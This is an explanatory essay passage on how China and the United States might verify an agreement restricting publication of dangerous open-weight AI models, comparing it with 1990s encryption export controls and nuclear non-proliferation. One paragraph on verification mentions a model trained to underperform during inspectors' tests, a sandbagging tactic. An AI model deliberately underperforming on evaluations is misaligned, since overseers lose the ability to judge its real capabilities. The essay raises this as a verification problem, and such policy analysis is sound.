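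Beijing appears to have two motives for control. The commerce ministry said malicious-code technology could threaten China and the rest of humanity if non-state groups obtained it. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views the hacking skills of Chinese models as strategic assets. Either motive could lead China to restrict publication without an international agreement. But a government that wants those skills for itself may keep developing them in secret, so its restriction would reduce the danger from small groups more than the danger from China.

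Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that Indian businesses that rely on Chinese open models may face uncertainty about future releases. They could keep the versions they already have, and the draft export controls would not stop Chinese companies from offering hosted access over the internet. A Chinese restriction would therefore make some users who now run the models themselves dependent on Chinese servers.

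### What an agreement would have to verify

China and the United States have a common interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and China's commerce ministry said the country wanted to work with others on the risks of AI technology spreading or getting out of control. An agreement on publication would be narrower than one on development, since both countries could still train models in secret and neither would have to reveal its military systems. Open release is also easy to detect, because the public has to be able to find the model.

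The harder task would be to identify dangerous models before anyone published them. The two governments would need a common threshold, a common set of tests and a way to run those tests on each other's models. British and American institutes examined Kimi K3's hacking skills shortly before its weights were released, which shows that foreign officials can sometimes test a Chinese model in advance. A thorough test would also let inspectors fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do the same. They could do this on the developer's computers, so the weights would not leave the building.

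A developer might submit a weaker model for testing than the one it meant to publish. Inspectors could detect the switch by recording a fingerprint of the weights they tested and comparing it with that of the published file, but only after publication. This check also would not stop a developer from training a model to perform below its ability during a test.

The two governments would also have to protect unpublished weights. If a dangerous Chinese model appeared on a file-sharing network, Beijing might blame a thief, and Washington could not easily tell whether officials had allowed the leak. An agreement could require minimum security standards and a joint investigation of each leak. But many useful inspections would reveal how a company protects its secrets, which could help a rival's spies steal them.

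Enforcement would also depend on developers in other countries. Suppose ten developers worldwide can build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of publishing one in breach of an international agreement. The chance of at least one breach is 40% in the first year and 92% over five years. If better security and heavy penalties cut each developer's chance to 0.5% a year, the five-year figure falls to 22%. Penalties such as the loss of chip supplies could deter developers, but imposing them after a release would not remove the published weights from circulation.

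### Encryption in the 1990s

The American government has tried to restrict powerful software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Many companies therefore sold foreign customers a weaker version of their software, with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tries a billion each second can test them all in about 18 minutes.

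U.S. export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. His supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild it. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption. In 2000 the government relaxed most of the controls and made it easy to publish encryption source code.

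Courts had meanwhile begun to question the rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges could consider what the code does and weigh the government's security interests.

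These rulings would help a developer challenge an American restriction, but they don't show that the developer would win. A court might give weights less protection than source code, because people write source code and read it to learn how a program works, whereas weights are billions of numbers that a training process produces and nobody can read directly. But a court could also treat a rule against publication as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before anything has been published, which American courts rarely allow. In 1979, however, a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

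Encryption is a good precedent for how hard software is to control after publication, and for how weak national rules are when foreign developers offer the same thing. It is a poor guide to controlling models before publication, because only a few organisations can train a leading model, whereas one skilled programmer could write PGP and the government could not watch everyone with that ability. Encryption also mainly protects its users, so its spread improved security much more than the spread of a model that could help create a pathogen would.

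### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear non-proliferation has worked much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Inspections explain only part of this success, because alliances and threats have also discouraged some countries from building a bomb.

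Nuclear inspectors can do their work because bombs need scarce material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one weapon. Countries make these materials in reactors and specialised plants, and inspectors weigh them, seal containers and compare records. These checks can reveal a theft because the store is short by the amount taken, but similar checks would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model, since the original would still be there.

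The advanced chips used for training are the closest equivalent to the uranium in a nuclear bomb. Few companies can make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. But unlike the amount of uranium a bomb needs, the number of chips needed to train a given model falls steadily as software improves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a fall of roughly two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 4 × 10^23 in five. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller data centres to stop people from building the same model.

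As in the treaty's bargain, countries without strong models might accept a restriction more readily if the leading powers guaranteed them access to hosted models. But Washington cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, so these countries would have reason to doubt such a guarantee unless several suppliers backed it or an international body controlled the servers.

Nuclear non-proliferation can survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Their weapons made the world more dangerous but did not give every other country a bomb. If a single developer published the weights of a dangerous model, everyone able to run it could get it, so a restriction on releasing weights would have to succeed far more completely than nuclear non-proliferation has.
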